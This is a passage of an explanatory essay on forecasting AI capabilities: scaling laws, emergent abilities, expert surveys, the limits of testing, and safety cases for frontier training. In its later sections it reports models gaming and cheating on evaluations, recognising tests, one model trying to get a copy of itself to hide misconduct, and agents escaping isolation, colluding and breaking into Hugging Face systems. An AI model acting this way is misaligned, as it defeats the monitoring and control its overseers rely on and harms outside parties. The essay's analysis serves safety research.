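The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of this kind. Shortly after GPT-4's training run started, OpenAI researchers predicted the model's final loss on a collection of the company's own code that was not in the training data. They used no partial results from the run, only a curve fitted to models trained with at most about a ten-thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4. The prediction was highly accurate.

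OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing power. They left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. The method needs problems that the small models solve at least occasionally, because a success rate of zero gives nothing to extrapolate. Trends can also reverse. On hindsight neglect, a test in which models judge whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 did much better.

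To use a scaling law, researchers run smaller versions of a model and assume that a pattern among them will continue to the large one. This is neither analysis nor running as described so far, because they don't derive the loss from the training code or run the large model. It is a real shortcut, since the small models take less compute, but no theorem guarantees that the pattern will hold. The prediction is also only statistical, so it gives the average quality of GPT-4's guesses about code but not any single answer.

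### From loss to particular abilities

Researchers have tried several ways of predicting what a model will be able to do. The most favourable result comes from *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), which predicts benchmark accuracy directly from training compute, without predicting the loss first. The formula fits several popular benchmarks, and one version also covers programming tests that allow repeated attempts. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) uses both training compute and the amount of context in the prompt. Its predictions held for models left out of the fit, over a thousandfold range of training compute.

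*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network instead of a fixed formula, because some abilities improve steadily with scale while others level off or get worse. The network is trained on the records of open models to predict later scores from earlier ones and from the losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its predictions of accuracy were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. Because it needs a model's earlier scores, it is better suited to predicting how a training run will continue than what a run that hasn't started will produce.

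Other work is less encouraging. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites findings that only a minority of scaling laws for particular tasks extrapolate reliably, and that models with nearly the same loss can differ substantially in ability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) indicates that the amount of computing used does not alone determine how well a model performs. *Post-training*, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text, brings out abilities to very different degrees in models that used similar amounts of computing.

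### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By their definition, nobody can predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. In one of their examples, arithmetic accuracy stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and the model has the same independent chance of getting each digit right.

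| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

The model gets steadily better at producing the individual digits of an answer, but a researcher who counts only perfect answers sees almost no improvement at first and then a rapid climb. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic, the improvement was smooth.

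Partial credit does not solve every such problem. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) explains why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict even when the loss is not. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2 per cent and the most likely wrong option 1 per cent, with most of the rest going to words that are not among the options. It gets the question right. A larger model gives the right answer 5 per cent but the wrong option 6 per cent, so it gets the question wrong even though its loss on the right answer has improved. To forecast the score, researchers must also predict the probabilities of the wrong options.

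In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of loss and ability in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The last column of the table converts each loss into a typical probability for the correct next token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Loss | Ability | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | Fluent conversation | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Productive step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
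| Later model | about 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics | 47% |

Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these losses. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them.

Models can also improve greatly with little change in loss. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and from models that reason at length before they answer. Someone who had forecast GPT-5.2's loss perfectly would have had little idea of how much more the model could do than GPT-4.

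Schaeffer and colleagues were therefore right that many sudden jumps in ability disappear under a better measure. But researchers often choose that measure after seeing the ability, and nobody has shown how to list in advance what a model with a given loss will be able to do. Wei and colleagues' pessimism about making such predictions has held up better.

### Expert forecasts

Experts can also use evidence that no formula includes, such as companies' plans and past surprises. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026 that included AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters* (people with an excellent record of prediction). One question was about *time horizon*, a measure by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes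 at a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need.

When the survey opened, the best time horizon for an 80 per cent success rate was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. With more than seven months of the year left, the public's forecast was already too low and the experts' was only 18 minutes above the new record.

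The preview came 18 days after the survey opened, and training a leading model takes much longer than that, so the model almost certainly existed already. The forecasters were therefore partly wrong about the present, because companies had systems that outsiders could not yet measure. They clearly expected too little on this benchmark, but a single benchmark is weak evidence about their judgement in general.

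Their longer forecasts are harder to check. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Under the survey's definition, such a system must outperform a professional in the top tenth on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. If the panel does agree, the median expert expects this in 2050, with a one in four chance that it happens by 2039 and the same chance that it happens after 2065.

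### What a clean test shows

After training, developers can run the model and see how often it fails. If they see no failures in 1,000 runs, they can rule out only failure rates above about 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A model with a 0.3 per cent failure rate would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰) of passing all 1,000 runs, yet it would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses. To show with the same confidence that a model fails less than once in a million uses, developers would need about three million runs without a failure.

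This calculation assumes that the test resembles actual use. The ring attack on KataGo had already shown that this assumption can be misleading. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar gap between testing and use for a model trained for long tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that the pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

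Even measuring what a model can do has become difficult. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, for example by using its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. METR got three very different estimates, depending on how it treated the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
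|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may hide an ability to solve the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative. The result also depends on how many cheating attempts METR detected, and it detected them at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

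METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. In this case, METR needed a forecast to interpret what it saw when it ran the system.

### Models that recognise tests

A test is also a poor guide if the model can tell that it is a test and behaves differently, as Ofria's self-copying programs did. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well language models could distinguish tests from ordinary use, using 1,000 prompts and records from 61 sources. Given one record of each kind, the best model would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human baseline. The experiment did not show that models behaved differently when they recognised a test.

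METR observed substantial awareness of this kind in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about the evaluation environment. OpenAI also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported such fairly obvious misconduct, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misconduct. But METR might become more worried if it saw much less misbehaviour in later models, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

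A cleaner test result might therefore mean that developers have made the model safer, or that the model has become better at passing tests. More tests of the same kind cannot distinguish these explanations. METR thinks telling them apart requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which outside testers do not usually get before a release.

### A test that did harm

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to its technical report, OpenAI ran the models in an isolated environment and switched off some safeguards so the results would reflect their full abilities. Agents based on the models escaped the environment and broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not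 detect suspicious activity until 19 July.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. METR thinks the main purpose of the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

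One of the investigators wrote a personal essay titled "The Hugging Face attack surprised me", first published on Planned Obsolescence. Yet earlier runs had provided warnings. OpenAI found that agents had left one another messages in May, and that staff had discovered similar activity after an alert in June but decided not to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these and other signals that the company missed. Running the agents had revealed the behaviour, but the people in charge did not recognise what it meant for later runs.

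The loan program can do no harm while someone waits for its output, but a capable agent acts while people are observing it, so they need some assurance about its behaviour before they run it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside the isolated test environments meant to provide that assurance.

### Safety cases before training

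OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to document a run's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. This kind of training has a model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever earns a high score. Ideally the document would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls such cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of AI ability brings new complexity.

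According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines say that someone outside the team that wrote the case must write a dissenting report on its weaknesses, and that each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should set thresholds that would block further work and track whether models recognise when they are being tested.

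These checks can expose a bad argument, but the case still needs evidence about a model that does not yet exist, and one source is smaller training runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it carried out smaller-scale training and evaluations to study the models' behaviour. Scaling laws use the same kind of evidence, but it is weaker here because the established laws predict loss and some test scores, not whether a larger model will try to get out of its environment.

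The environment is easier to analyse than the model, since people built it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company relies heavily on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's intentions, and that frontier training should have no live internet access. If a computer has no physical connection to any other, we can know that a model on it cannot send messages over a network without understanding the model. But OpenAI's research systems are far more complicated, and the July agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in a service meant to supply them with software. The security of such a system depends on the attacker's skill. OpenAI has its strongest models attack the system to find flaws, but this doesn't test it against a better model. The safety case therefore needs an upper limit on the new model's hacking skill, the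 kind of ability that developers have found hard to forecast.

Developers can reduce this problem by renewing the case as training proceeds, so that it has to justify only the next stretch of training. They save versions of the model along the way, and each resembles the next much more closely than a separate small model would. The guidelines propose using these versions to look for flaws in the containment, and pausing the run automatically if nobody responds to an urgent alert. The case still depends on the model not improving too sharply between checks and being unable to evade the monitors. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitors add about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the activity they watch, and that staff should pause that activity if they cannot dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes.

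In OpenAI's post, Pachocki proposes another kind of checkpoint. Developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not train past a limit until they reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One advantage is that nobody has to predict which abilities will appear beyond the limit. But loss alone would barely have reflected the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, so the other measurements would have to detect what post-training adds.
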